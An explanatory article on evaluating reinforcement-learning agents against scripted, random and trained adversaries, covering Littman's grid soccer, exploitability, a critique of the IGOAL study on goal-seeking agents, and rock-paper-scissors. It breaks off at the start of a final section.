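# Testing the robustness of reinforcement-learning agents with predictable and random adversaries

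## Scripted, random and trained opponents, and what robustness means

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes a situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that led to more reward. Researchers have trained agents to play board games and video games, steer simulated robots and cars, and defend computer networks. Many of these tasks involve a second player whose choices affect the agent's reward. Researchers need to supply that player for both training and testing, and the easiest kind to supply is a program with fixed rules.

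An agent that beats a scripted opponent may have learned to play the game well or only to exploit that opponent, and you can't tell which from the score alone. Purves, Liò and Cangea argued that predictable adversaries are misleading for this reason, and tested their agents against a random one instead. Whether randomness solves the problem depends on what "robust" means, which a small game can help explain.

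Michael Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) uses a miniature version of soccer. Two players stand on different squares of a four-by-five grid, and one has the ball. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to move north, south, east or west or to stand still, and the computer carries out the two moves in random order. A player that tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the player already standing there. Carrying the ball into the goal earns one point.

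The positions of the players and the ball make up the state, s. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and the opponent's policy is σ. The return is the total reward over a game, usually with later rewards counting for less (Littman reduced them by a tenth per turn). J(π, σ) is the agent's expected return, the average over very many games between π and σ.

### The opponent as part of the surroundings

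Suppose the agent has the ball and moves east into an empty square, while the opponent stands directly north of that square. The agent loses the ball only if the opponent steps south into the same square and the computer, which orders the two moves at random, carries out the opponent's move first. The chance of losing the ball is therefore half the chance that the opponent steps south. It is 10% against an opponent that picks each of its five actions equally often, 50% against a scripted defender that always steps south, and zero against one that never does. The rules of soccer are the same in all three cases, but the opponent's behavior changes the environment the agent learns from.

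The general formula does the same sum over all the opponent's actions, b:

T_σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

T on the right is the probability, under the rules of the game, that state s leads to state s′ when the agent plays a and the opponent plays b. On the left, the opponent's choices have been averaged into the transition probabilities, and rewards are averaged in the same way. The result is a one-player problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves that the optimal policy for this problem is the best response to σ, meaning the policy that does as well as possible against that one opponent. An agent that trains successfully against a script therefore approaches the best response to that script, which may not be good play against anyone else.

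The reduction holds only if the opponent does not change while the agent learns. If the opponent remembers earlier moves, its memory must be part of the state, and if the agent cannot see that memory, it faces a problem with hidden information. The reduction also applies to a pool of opponents. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) treats a random mixture of fixed policies as one fixed opponent, provided that the state includes the history of play, from which the agent can infer which policy it is probably facing.

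The formula also applies when researchers freeze the agent and let an attacker learn, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did in *Adversarial Policies*, because the agent then becomes part of the attacker's surroundings. Researchers train an adversary this way, using ordinary reinforcement learning with the agent's failure as the reward. This assumes that the agent stops learning when the test begins. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalled critics of his own work who asked why it should, since an agent that kept adapting could correct a habit as soon as an opponent began to exploit it. He conceded that separating learning from testing is awkward but thought it reasonable to want a finished policy that is hard to exploit. Gleave and colleagues add that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

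### One opponent, many opponents, the worst opponent

Littman trained four soccer policies for a million steps each. Two used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of every action in every state and always takes the action with the highest estimate. The other two used his variant, minimax-Q, which assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply. A minimax-Q policy may randomize among its actions. For each method, one policy learned against a random opponent and one against another learner of the same design. He then tested each policy against a random opponent, a deterministic hand-built player with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and a "challenger" trained specifically to beat that policy.

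| Policy and its training opponent | Won against random | Won against hand-built | Won against own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random opponent | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, fellow learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random opponent | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, fellow learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

The policy in the bottom row looks the strongest against the other opponents but wins no games against its challenger. Littman found that it had by luck learned a perfect defence against the hand-built player, and he judged that a slightly different opponent would have reversed the result. The zeros occur because Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence.

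Each column of the table gives the score against one opponent, J(π, σ₀). Average-case robustness is the weighted mean score over a stated set of opponents, Σ_k w_k · J(π, σ_k), where w_k is the share of games played against opponent k. Worst-case robustness is min_σ J(π, σ), the agent's return against the permitted opponent that lowers it most. "Robustness" is used for all of these and more. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) uses it for agents that cope with unfamiliar environments and inputs as well as unfamiliar co-players. A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the opponents or conditions and whether it refers to the average or the worst case.

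The choice of opponents can reverse a ranking. Averaged over the random and hand-built opponents, the bottom policy in Littman's table wins 87.9% of its games and the better minimax policy wins 76.5%, but the order flips against the challengers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports a similar problem even with only trained adversaries, which distorted the agents' observations instead of playing against them. Across 432 of these adversaries, an agent that failed catastrophically against some ranked first by both mean and median, ahead of one that never collapsed. Andam and colleagues therefore report the minimum, along with the average over the worst few per cent of adversaries, which is a compromise between the minimum and the overall mean.

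How much does a good score against one opponent reveal about the worst case? For any opponent σ₀ that the tester might choose,

min_σ J(π, σ) ≤ J(π, σ₀),

because σ₀ is itself one of the policies over which the minimum runs.

So an agent's score against any single opponent is only an upper bound on its worst-case score. The same is true of its score against a random adversary, which is one more σ, and of its average score over a pool, since an average can't be lower than its lowest member. A good result therefore doesn't rule out a weakness that some other opponent could exploit, though a bad result does prove one. Real scores also carry sampling error because they come from a finite number of games.

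A trained adversary also gives only an upper bound on an agent's worst-case performance. The bound is usually tighter, but a badly trained adversary makes an agent look better than it is. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) tested a learned attacker on simple poker policies whose worst case could be calculated exactly. The attacker won 98.9% of what a perfect attacker would have won against a player that picks its actions at random, but only 69% against a player that always calls. Andam and colleagues found little overlap between the attacker settings that gave the strongest attacks on one defence and those that worked on another. They ran 2,328 learned attackers against every agent, which still gives only an upper bound, though a much more credible one.

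### Best response and exploitability

The opponent that attains the minimum is the best response to the agent, at least in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The game below is a single round in which each side has two actions. The agent's payoffs come from one state of an example in Garrido-Merchán's monograph; the action names are added here.

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
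|---|---|---|
| Agent plays up | 0 | 3 |
| Agent plays down | 2 | −1 |

If the agent plays up half the time, it averages 1 whatever the opponent does. The opponent, by playing left two-thirds of the time, can hold any agent to 1. That number is the value of the game, v*, the result under perfect play by both sides. Exploitability is the shortfall from it against a best response:

exploitability(π) = v* − min_σ J(π, σ)

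An agent that always plays up meets its best response in an opponent that always plays left. It then earns 0, so its exploitability is 1. The same arithmetic for three policies gives:

| Agent's policy | Against left 25%, right 75% | Against random (50/50) | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Up 80% of the time | 1.75 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Up 50% of the time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

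Scores against both fixed opponents, the lopsided one and the random one, rank the policies in the reverse order of their worst-case performance. Always playing up is the best response to the random opponent, and an agent that trained against it long enough would learn to do that.

A strong opponent is not necessarily a best response either. In Leduc poker, a small, simplified form of the game, Timbers and colleagues tested an agent trained with a standard learning method against a near-perfect player, and the agent lost 0.72 chips a game. Exact best responses would have won about 2.4 chips a game against it. The near-perfect player won less because it plays to limit its own losses rather than to exploit its opponent's mistakes.

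Exploitability also misses some differences between agents. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest looking as well at how much training an attacker needs to find the win. Exploitability cannot show which policy profits more from a weak player either. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) compares several perfect-play policies for Kuhn poker, a three-card game. All have the same worst case, a loss of about one-eighteenth of a chip per hand, but they earn different amounts from a fixed opponent that folds too often. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, conclude that a good agent should do well on both average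 return and resistance to attack, and they measure the two separately.

### What is random, and what is predictable

The word "random" causes needless confusion in this literature because it can describe different parts of a test. The simulated robot contests of Gleave and colleagues involve three kinds of randomness. One of their comparison opponents takes random actions at every step, which makes it a random adversary in the strict sense. The agents under attack had earlier trained against old versions of their opponents picked at random, but each chosen opponent played in its usual, possibly quite skilled, way. In the penalty shoot-out, the starting positions of the kicker, the goalkeeper and the ball are random.

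Random actions replace σ with a policy that ignores the situation. Picking an opponent at random from a pool leaves each member's habits unchanged, and an agent may learn to recognise which one it has met and adapt to it. Randomised starting conditions stop an agent from memorising one sequence of moves, but they leave σ unchanged, so a scripted opponent that always dives left will still do so wherever it begins.

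"Predictable" also needs a careful definition. Lanctot and colleagues collected 43 programs that play repeated rock-paper-scissors, and the simplest of them show how predictability can vary. RockBot and PiBot are deterministic. RockBot always plays rock, while PiBot follows a fixed sequence derived from the digits of pi. That sequence looks patternless but is the same in every game, so an agent with enough memory could learn it. Switchalot is a partly random script that repeats its last move 12% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two, so its next move is uncertain but can be guessed more often than chance. RandBot always plays each move with probability one third. Its whole policy can be written in one line, but no opponent can expect to guess its next move more than a third of the time.

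RandBot's case matters most for the argument about random adversaries. An agent can't learn cues that reveal a random opponent's next action, but it can still exploit regularity in the opponent's policy. In the soccer example, a random defender steps into the gap one time in five, and an agent can learn to rely on that probability as much as on a scripted move. Littman's Q-learner that trained against the random opponent seems to have done so. It won nearly all of its games against that opponent and finished 11,300 of them in 100,000 steps, while the other three policies finished between 6,500 and 8,600. It then lost almost three-quarters of its games against the hand-built player.

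An agent that doesn't depend on any one opponent's habits can thus still lose to an opponent that searches for its weaknesses. The search need not be sophisticated. In experiments in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained attacker learned to beat the policies from every training method compared, but human testers also beat the policies they faced fairly consistently, using a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks. Scripted, random and trained opponents place different demands on an agent, so how informative a test is depends on the opponent it uses. The following sections draw on studies ranging from rock-paper-scissors to network defence to examine which failures each kind of opponent exposes.

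## Purves, Liò and Cangea's test of goal-seeking agents against a random adversary

Purves, Liò and Cangea (2022) argue for testing against a random adversary in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary*, a study of agents that must reach assigned goals while another player interferes. Their motivation was robotics. A robot's motors and sensors are imperfect, so an agent trained in a clean simulation may fail on a real machine. One remedy is to train it alongside an adversary that disturbs its actions. They presented the work in 2020 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and posted it online two years later. Much of the paper concerns a new training method, IGOAL, and the argument about adversaries comes from the need to choose one to test it against.

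Purves and colleagues objected to using a deterministic adversary (one that always makes the same move in the same situation) because an agent might learn to offset its moves. They considered a random adversary a better benchmark because its next move is impossible to anticipate. But random interference might be too mild to challenge the agent, so they also ran tests against "competent" adversaries, which obstruct the agent on purpose.

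They put the case for randomness in terms of entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next action is. For an adversary that takes action b with probability p(b),

H = −Σ_b p(b) log₂ p(b).

With two possible actions, an adversary that always picks the same one has an entropy of zero. One that picks it 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and one that tosses a fair coin has 1 bit, the maximum. The paper attributes maximum entropy to any "stochastic" adversary, but only equal probabilities achieve it. Entropy also doesn't depend on what the actions do. An adversary that always makes the most damaging move can have an entropy of zero, and it is a harder opponent than the coin-tosser. High entropy therefore prevents an agent from getting an undeserved score by anticipating the next move, but it doesn't measure how demanding the test is.

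### DigitFlip and CLEVR-Play

DigitFlip imitates a perpetual desk calendar, in which someone changes the date by turning over numbered cards. It has n digits, each running from 0 to r. The agent stands at one digit and has two actions. FLIP raises that digit by one, or returns it to 0 if it is already at r, and MOVE takes the agent to the next digit, or from the last digit back to the first. The agent's goal is to set all the digits to particular values. The adversary has its own position and the same two actions, and the agent can see the adversary's position.

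This example uses the version with four digits that run from 0 to 2. The digits show 0 1 0 0 and the goal is 1 2 0 0. The agent is at the first digit and the adversary is at the third. Without interference, the agent would need three actions: FLIP, MOVE, FLIP. The game below is invented to show what interference can do.

| Turn | Agent | Digits | Adversary | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FLIP first digit | 1 1 0 0 | FLIP third digit | 1 1 1 0 |
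| 2 | MOVE to second | 1 1 1 0 | MOVE to fourth | 1 1 1 0 |
| 3 | FLIP second digit | 1 2 1 0 | FLIP fourth digit | 1 2 1 1 |

The agent has taken the three actions it originally needed and is now six actions from its goal. Digits only go up, so each 1 that should be a 0 needs two flips, and the agent has to walk to both digits.

A random adversary would produce this sequence one time in eight. Some of its flips would help the agent, because flipping a wrong digit brings it one flip closer to its target, while flipping a correct digit leaves it two flips away. If the digits are set at random, these effects cancel on average. As the agent nears its goal, random flips do more harm than good. With three digits correct and the remaining digit one flip from its target, a flip at a random position adds an average of 1.25 flips to the agent's work.

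CLEVR-Play is a physics simulation that Purves and colleagues adapted from CLEVR-Robot. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced CLEVR-Robot for agents that rearrange up to five objects to match statements in English. The player in CLEVR-Robot can jump to any spot before pushing an object, but CLEVR-Play removes this ability. The agent steers a small mass by pushing it in one of eight compass directions or not at all, and each push changes the mass's velocity. The agent succeeds when the mass comes within 0.1 units of a target location. After each of the agent's actions, the adversary acts on the same mass. The design also includes a higher-level agent to handle goals stated in language, but the experiments cover only the steering.

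Random interference is mild here because the eight possible pushes, if equally strong, cancel on average. Sixteen random actions typically add up to a net push a little under four times the strength of a single one, whereas an adversary that always pushed the same way would produce one sixteen times as strong.

### Learning from goals the agent missed

In both environments the reward is −1 after every step until the agent reaches its goal, and then 0. An agent that has never reached a goal has received only −1, so it cannot tell better actions from worse. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by changing the goal after the episode ends. Suppose the agent in the example runs out of time with the digits at 1 2 1 1. The training program stores the episode as it happened, then stores it again as though 1 2 1 1 had been the goal. In the second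 copy the final step succeeded, so the agent can learn how to reach that setting. DigitFlip extends the paper's illustrative task, in which an agent flips individual bits to match a target. On that task, a standard learning algorithm managed up to 13 bits without hindsight replay and up to 50 with it.

Ordinary hindsight replay, or HER, picks substitute goals at random from those the agent went on to reach. Purves and colleagues' variant, EHER, does so half the time and otherwise picks the goal for which the agent's prediction of future reward differed most from what the recorded step implied. In easy DigitFlip without an adversary, agents using either method ended with success rates close to 1.0, and EHER agents reached that level first. EHER's advantage was greater in larger versions of the task.

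Adding an adversary complicates the method in a way that the paper does not discuss. Andrychowicz and colleagues justify swapping goals on the ground that the goal affects the agent's choices but not how the environment responds. That remains true with a random adversary, which ignores the goal. But a competent adversary, which is part of the agent's environment, tries to drive the digits away from whatever goal the agent has. When the training program relabels an episode with a new goal, the stored moves still show the adversary obstructing the old one, so the agent may learn that the new goal is easier to reach than it would be in play. The mismatch evidently did not prevent the agents in the study from learning in a game this small.

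### How IGOAL works

To prepare an agent for any adversary, IGOAL (Iterative Goal-Oriented Adversary Learning) trains it against a series of adversaries instead of only the strongest one available. Purves and colleagues worried that an agent trained against the strongest adversary for long enough would specialise in countering it and do poorly against others.

Training starts with a random adversary while the agent learns the basics of reaching goals with the help of EHER. The program then replaces the random adversary with a fixed copy of the agent's current policy. The agent keeps learning, and the program updates the copy every h training steps, so the adversary improves in stages as the agent does. This is a form of self-play, though Purves and colleagues distinguish it from methods that use self-play to choose the agent's goals.

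A policy trained to reach goals can also be used to obstruct the agent, because the goal is one of its inputs. If the agent is trying to reach 1 2 0 0, the program gives the copy the goal 2 0 1 1, the setting from which the agent would need the most flips to reach its own goal. The program also swaps the two players' positions in the copy's input. The copy then pursues its assigned goal as it learned to do.

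The paper describes the adversary's target as n/2 flips from the agent's goal on every digit. This looks like a slip, since the number of digits doesn't affect how far one digit can be from its target. Digits only go up, so the worst value is always the one just past the goal, which takes r flips to correct. In the four-digit game with values from 0 to 2, both rules give two flips, so the slip probably didn't affect the results.

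### Agents facing a random adversary

For the main DigitFlip test, Purves and colleagues trained six agents in each of three conditions and plotted their median success rates during training. One group trained and was tested with a random adversary, another trained and was tested with no adversary, and the IGOAL group was tested with a random adversary. The IGOAL agents learned fastest and reached the highest success rate, surprisingly doing better than even the agents that faced no adversary. Random interference clearly held back the group that had trained against it without IGOAL. The CLEVR-Play results followed the same pattern.

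Purves and colleagues considered two mundane explanations for the surprising result and rejected both. The first was that an adversary somehow makes the task easier. They replied that agents needed about twice as many steps to reach a goal in DigitFlip when the adversary was present, and that agents without IGOAL took much longer to learn. The second was that IGOAL agents had learned to counter the adversary's moves. They replied that random moves are unpredictable, and that the agents could not have trained to rely on a specific policy.

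The reply about predictability is too strong. IGOAL agents begin training against a random adversary, the same policy used in the test, so they could have learned the probabilities of its moves even though they couldn't predict any single move.

The reply about difficulty is stronger but incomplete, because interference that makes episodes longer doesn't necessarily make them fail more often. A half-trained agent in DigitFlip might choose MOVE at all four positions and, with no adversary, circle forever. A random flip would change the digits and might break the loop, so interference could lengthen the typical episode while still letting some succeed that would otherwise have failed. This can't fully explain the IGOAL agents' lead over the group that had no adversary, since the agents trained without IGOAL received the same random interference and did worse, but it could explain part of it.

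The reported comparison doesn't include a test of IGOAL agents with no adversary present. It changes both the training method and the test conditions, so it can't separate their effects. An agent trained to withstand adversaries also may not do well without them. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) tested wind-farm controllers from successive rounds of training against adversaries and found that one had effectively lost the ability to operate in clean conditions.

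IGOAL's lead suggests that the other agents had not finished learning. A perfect agent in four-digit DigitFlip can reach any goal within eleven actions if nobody interferes, because it needs at most two flips for each digit and three moves between digits. Given enough time, its success rate would be 1.0. If agents trained without an adversary scored lower, they had not fully learned the game. Much the same applies to agents that trained against the random adversary throughout. They were learning the best response to that adversary, so IGOAL agents could come out ahead only while that learning was incomplete.

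The result is therefore evidence that IGOAL helps agents learn the task faster or more reliably within a given amount of training. It is weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar opponents, since both groups tested against the random adversary had already trained against it. CLEVR-Play adds little evidence because agents there reached a consistent success rate of 1.0 after about 1,000 training steps even without an adversary, which left IGOAL little room to improve on them except early in training.

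Two inconsistencies in the paper make the size of the effect harder to judge. According to the text, the comparison agents used ordinary HER, but according to the caption to the DigitFlip graph, every group used EHER. If the text is right, EHER may account for some of IGOAL's lead, since it helped agents learn sooner in the easy game. The paper also defines the easy version as four digits with values up to 2, but labels one graph of it as five digits with values up to 3. The four-digit game has 324 combinations of digits and agent position, and the five-digit game has 5,120. Both are far smaller than the hard version, which has more than 17 million and was not used in the IGOAL experiments.

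### Agents facing competent adversaries

Purves and colleagues define a competent adversary as one that achieves a consistent success rate of 1.0 against a random adversary. This rate measures how well it reaches its own goals despite random interference, but not how often it makes another agent fail. A consistent 1.0 is a reasonable sign that it can steer the digits toward its goals. The harder test therefore also depends on the random adversary, which is used to decide which adversaries count as competent.

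Purves, Liò and Cangea trained six competent adversaries separately with IGOAL and picked one at random for each test in easy DigitFlip. IGOAL agents did much better than agents trained without it, which appeared unable to make meaningful progress. They concluded that IGOAL's success could not come from learning to counter one specific adversary.

That conclusion is partly fair, because the agents had not met any of the six. But all six came from the method that produced the agents' training opponents, copies that pursue the setting furthest from the agent's goal, so they may have resembled those opponents. Separate runs of one method do sometimes produce policies that work badly together. In a simple game of laser tag, *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that a policy lost 34.2% of its reward when paired with a policy from another run instead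 of the one it had trained with. Two other games in the study showed no such effect. I expect competent adversaries in DigitFlip to resemble one another closely, because the game has only two actions and, for each goal, one worst setting to aim for.

The comparison group is harder to interpret because its training is unclear. The text describes the six adversaries as unseen in training, but the graph's caption could mean that the agents without IGOAL trained against them. If those agents had never met a skilled adversary, the test compared agents experienced in facing deliberate obstruction with agents new to it, so a large gap is unsurprising. If they had trained against the six from the start, their failure would instead mean that a strong adversary can stop an untrained agent from learning at all.

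This is not a worst-case test under either reading, because the six adversaries were not trained to exploit the particular agents they faced. They are therefore held-out opponents rather than trained adversaries in the sense used here. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test on simulated robots by training a new adversary against each finished agent.

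Four-digit DigitFlip would allow an even better test, because the digits, the two players' positions and the agent's goal make only 104,976 combinations. With the agent frozen, a computer could work backwards through them to find the adversary's most damaging action in each, which would give the agent's exact worst case. The same method would give the value of the game under perfect play, and so the agent's exploitability.

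### Whether the adversary has to improve

In their last experiment, Purves and colleagues asked why IGOAL works. They trained two agents in parallel. One used IGOAL as normal and faced copies of itself, while the other faced copies of the first agent. Both learned at almost the same rate. Purves and colleagues inferred that IGOAL works because the adversary grows more competent, and that an agent doesn't need to play against itself.

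The experiment supports the point about self-play but can't establish the point about growth, because the adversary grew in both conditions. The agents that faced only a random adversary provide one comparison with an opponent that never improved, but that opponent was also the weakest in the study. A proper test would need an adversary that was skilled from the start, or the same series of IGOAL adversaries in shuffled order.

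The shuffled version matters because a steadily improving adversary also exposes the agent to a variety of adversaries, and variety alone may help. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained against attacks of a single strength coped well with that strength but poorly with much weaker or stronger attacks. Agents trained against attacks of random strength coped with a wider range, although their training did not get steadily harder.

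There is better evidence for a gradual increase in later work. Reddi and colleagues also began with a random adversary, but replaced IGOAL's jumps with a continuous setting called the temperature, α. In each state s, their adversary chooses action b with probability proportional to

exp(−J(s, b) / α),

where J(s, b) is the agent's expected return if the adversary takes that action. Suppose that FLIP would cost the agent one point more than MOVE. At a temperature of 10 the adversary flips 52.5% of the time, which is close to random. It flips 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost always at 0.1. The training program lowers the temperature only while the agent's performance stays above a set threshold.

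Across 15 simulated control tasks, Reddi and colleagues found that agents trained this way scored 4.2% higher than agents trained without an adversary, while agents whose adversary learned without that restraint scored 5.7% lower. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*: an unrestrained adversary keeps pushing a simulated walker into states it can't recover from, where it learns little. When they weakened the attacks while the walker was already unstable, it learned to walk better and more consistently.

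In the formula, raising the temperature makes the adversary less predictable but also less responsive to what would hurt the agent, until at maximum entropy its actions don't depend on the agent's weaknesses at all.

### Random and trained interference compared

Purves and colleagues used random and competent adversaries in separate experiments and plotted success as curves, so it is hard to tell how well one result predicts the other. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*, compared the two directly at about the same time. They trained a robot claw in simulation to rotate an object 180 degrees, then tested it on a physical robot while adding disturbances to the commands sent to its joints. The disturbances were either random or chosen by a trained adversary, and both kinds had the same maximum size. Without disturbances, every agent succeeded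 100% of the time.

| Agent | Disturbance | Size 0.5 | Size 0.8 | Size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with an adversary | Random | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Trained without one | Random | 88% | 82% | 38% |
| Trained with an adversary | Trained | 86% | 4% | 2% |
| Trained without one | Trained | 2% | 0% | 0% |

At size 0.5, the ordinary agent succeeded 88% of the time against random disturbances but only 2% against trained ones, even though the adversary had trained alongside the other agent and never against this one. The agent trained with an adversary was much more robust, but its results against random disturbances were also a poor guide to how it would perform against trained ones. At size 0.8, it succeeded 94% of the time against random disturbances and 4% against trained ones.

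A second task is closer to the Purves study because it combined changing goals, sparse rewards and hindsight replay. In simulation, one robot arm had to place a block at a target while another arm interfered. When the second arm moved at random, the adversarially trained agent succeeded about 64% of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary agent. When a trained adversary controlled the second arm, the adversarially trained agent succeeded about 50% of the time and the ordinary agent about 30%. A tester who used only random interference would have seen no benefit from adversarial training and might have chosen the ordinary agent.

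Training against random movement may also fail to prepare an agent for a skilled opponent. In *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo (2025) trained simulated four-legged robots to walk past a moving obstacle. Robots trained with a randomly moving obstacle scored zero when a skilled adversary controlled it, while robots trained with an obstacle that gradually progressed from random to skilled movement did best. But the test course also contained two extra fixed obstacles, so the skilled adversary may not be the only reason for the zero score.

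### The claim about predictable adversaries

Purves and colleagues cite *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) for the idea that a random adversary can stand in for the imperfections of the physical world. Pinto and colleagues did treat modelling errors as disturbances, but they proposed a learned adversary "instead of using either a random or a fixed-adversary". They worried that the agent could overfit to a fixed adversary's actions, which is close to Purves and colleagues' own worry about deterministic adversaries. They were writing about training, not testing, so the passage doesn't refute the use of a random adversary as a benchmark, but the case for that benchmark has to rest on the entropy argument without their support.

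The study also doesn't test the other half of that argument, that predictable adversaries give misleading results. This claim is the paper's reason for choosing its tests, but none of its experiments includes a scripted adversary. One would have been easy to add in DigitFlip. For example, an adversary that alternates FLIP and MOVE changes each digit in turn on a fixed schedule. Purves and colleagues could have trained agents against it, measured their success, and then changed the schedule or substituted a random adversary. If success fell sharply, and agents trained under the new conditions could still succeed there, this would have shown that the original agents depended on the script.

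## Rock-paper-scissors: what a score against a random player can measure

Purves and colleagues chose a random adversary because nobody can anticipate its moves. Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to analyze exactly, and in this game we learn nothing about an agent from its score against such an adversary.

### Every policy scores zero

A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A uniformly random player picks rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. If the agent plays rock, it draws with rock, loses to paper and beats scissors, so its expected payoff is

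(1/3)(0) + (1/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = 0.

Paper and scissors give the same three terms in a different order, so their expected scores are also zero. An agent that mixes its moves has an expected score of zero too, because its score is a weighted average of those three.

Using the history of play doesn't help. Let h be everything that has happened so far, π(a | h) the probability that the agent then plays a, and u(a, b) its payoff when the opponent plays b. The random player's next move doesn't depend on h or on what the agent is about to do, so the agent's expected payoff in the next round is

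Σ_a π(a | h) · Σ_b (1/3) · u(a, b) = Σ_a π(a | h) · 0 = 0.

This is true after every possible history, so the expected total over a whole match is also zero.

Playing more matches would not separate good agents from bad ones. Each round against a random player is equally likely to be a win, a draw or a loss, whatever the agent does and whatever happened in earlier rounds. All agents' scores therefore have the same average and spread, and differ only by luck. Over 1,000 rounds, luck typically moves a score by about 26 points.

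Lanctot and colleagues had four sizes of the language model Chinchilla predict each opponent's next move and play the move that beats it. Against RandBot, the uniformly random player, the models averaged 1.1, 3.4, 6.3 and −3.7 points per 1,000-round match, from smallest to largest. Each figure is an average of ten matches, and luck typically moves such an average by about 8 points. Against Iocaine Powder, a program that won a competition in 1999, the smallest model lost 323 points a match and the largest lost 29.

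An opponent that knows the agent's policy can do much better than a random one. Suppose the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. An opponent gains r − s per round by always playing paper, p − r by always playing scissors, and s − p by always playing rock. The largest of these is the agent's worst-case loss, which is 0 for uniform play and 1 for always playing rock. The table compares calculated worst cases with the largest average loss that Lanctot and colleagues measured when each program played all 43 in their collection. For programs that consider their own last move, the calculation uses the probabilities that follow that move.

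| Policy | Expected score against random | Worst-case loss, per 1,000 rounds | Largest measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (RandBot) | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Repeats its last move 12% of the time (Switchalot) | 0 | 320 | 315.6 |
| Scissors 60%, others 20% each (R226Bot) | 0 | 400 | 399.8 |
| Never repeats its last move (SwitchBot) | 0 | 500 | 497.2 |
| Always rock (RockBot) | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
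| Fixed sequence from the digits of pi (PiBot) | 0 | 1,000 | 81 |

The last two columns match closely except for PiBot. An opponent that had stored PiBot's sequence would win every round, but none of the 43 programs had stored it. Testing against a pool of opponents reveals only the weaknesses that its members can exploit.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested language models against an adversary that could read their move probabilities. In each round, it played the counter to the model's most likely move. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 lost a net 15 rounds per 100 before the additional training that turns a language model into an assistant, and 50 per 100 after it. Against a random player, both versions would break even. Their worst-case losses may be even larger, because the adversary looked only one round ahead.

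The tie between policies depends on the payoffs, and a small change to them makes the random test misleading. Suppose the winner gains 2 points and the loser loses 2 when rock beats scissors. Always playing rock now earns an average of one third of a point per round against a random player. Perfect play, which is rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time, still earns zero. A tester who used only the random player would therefore prefer the agent that always plays rock, even though that agent loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper.

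### Unpredictable actions from a fixed policy

RandBot's policy is fixed and fully known, but its next move is unpredictable. To the agent, such an opponent is like a die that the game rolls after each of the agent's moves. In many games an agent can learn the best response to this kind of opponent, as Littman's soccer players did, but in ordinary rock-paper-scissors there is nothing to learn because every policy is a best response to uniform play.

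Unlike a random player, an adaptive opponent can be predictable and still exploit a fixed strategy. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) uses a bot that counts how often the player has repeated the last move, switched to the move that beats it, and switched to the move it beats. The bot predicts that the player will do whichever has been most common and plays the move that beats the predicted one. Anyone who knows the counts can predict the bot's next move unless there is a tie, so the entropy of that move given the counts is usually zero. Against a player who always chooses rock, the bot soon settles on paper and wins every round from then on.

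More rounds against a random player give a more precise estimate of the same average, but an adaptive bot can use the extra rounds to learn, which changes the quantity the tester is trying to estimate. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* describes a procedure that first screened strategies against the bot and then verified the one it picked. In one comparison, a larger budget lengthened the first screen from 2 rounds to 32, so the bot had learned more about the strategy by the time verification began.

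Even a random player's moves can be predictable in practice, because computers usually generate "random" moves with a deterministic formula. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, an online discussion of the contest he was organising, Billings (1999) reported that Tim Dierks had reverse-engineered the random number generator. Dierks's program, Nostradamus, scored 100% against the random player. The proof that every policy scores zero assumes that the agent has no information about the next move, so a tester must hide the generator's seed and internal state from the agent.

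### When a random opponent is informative

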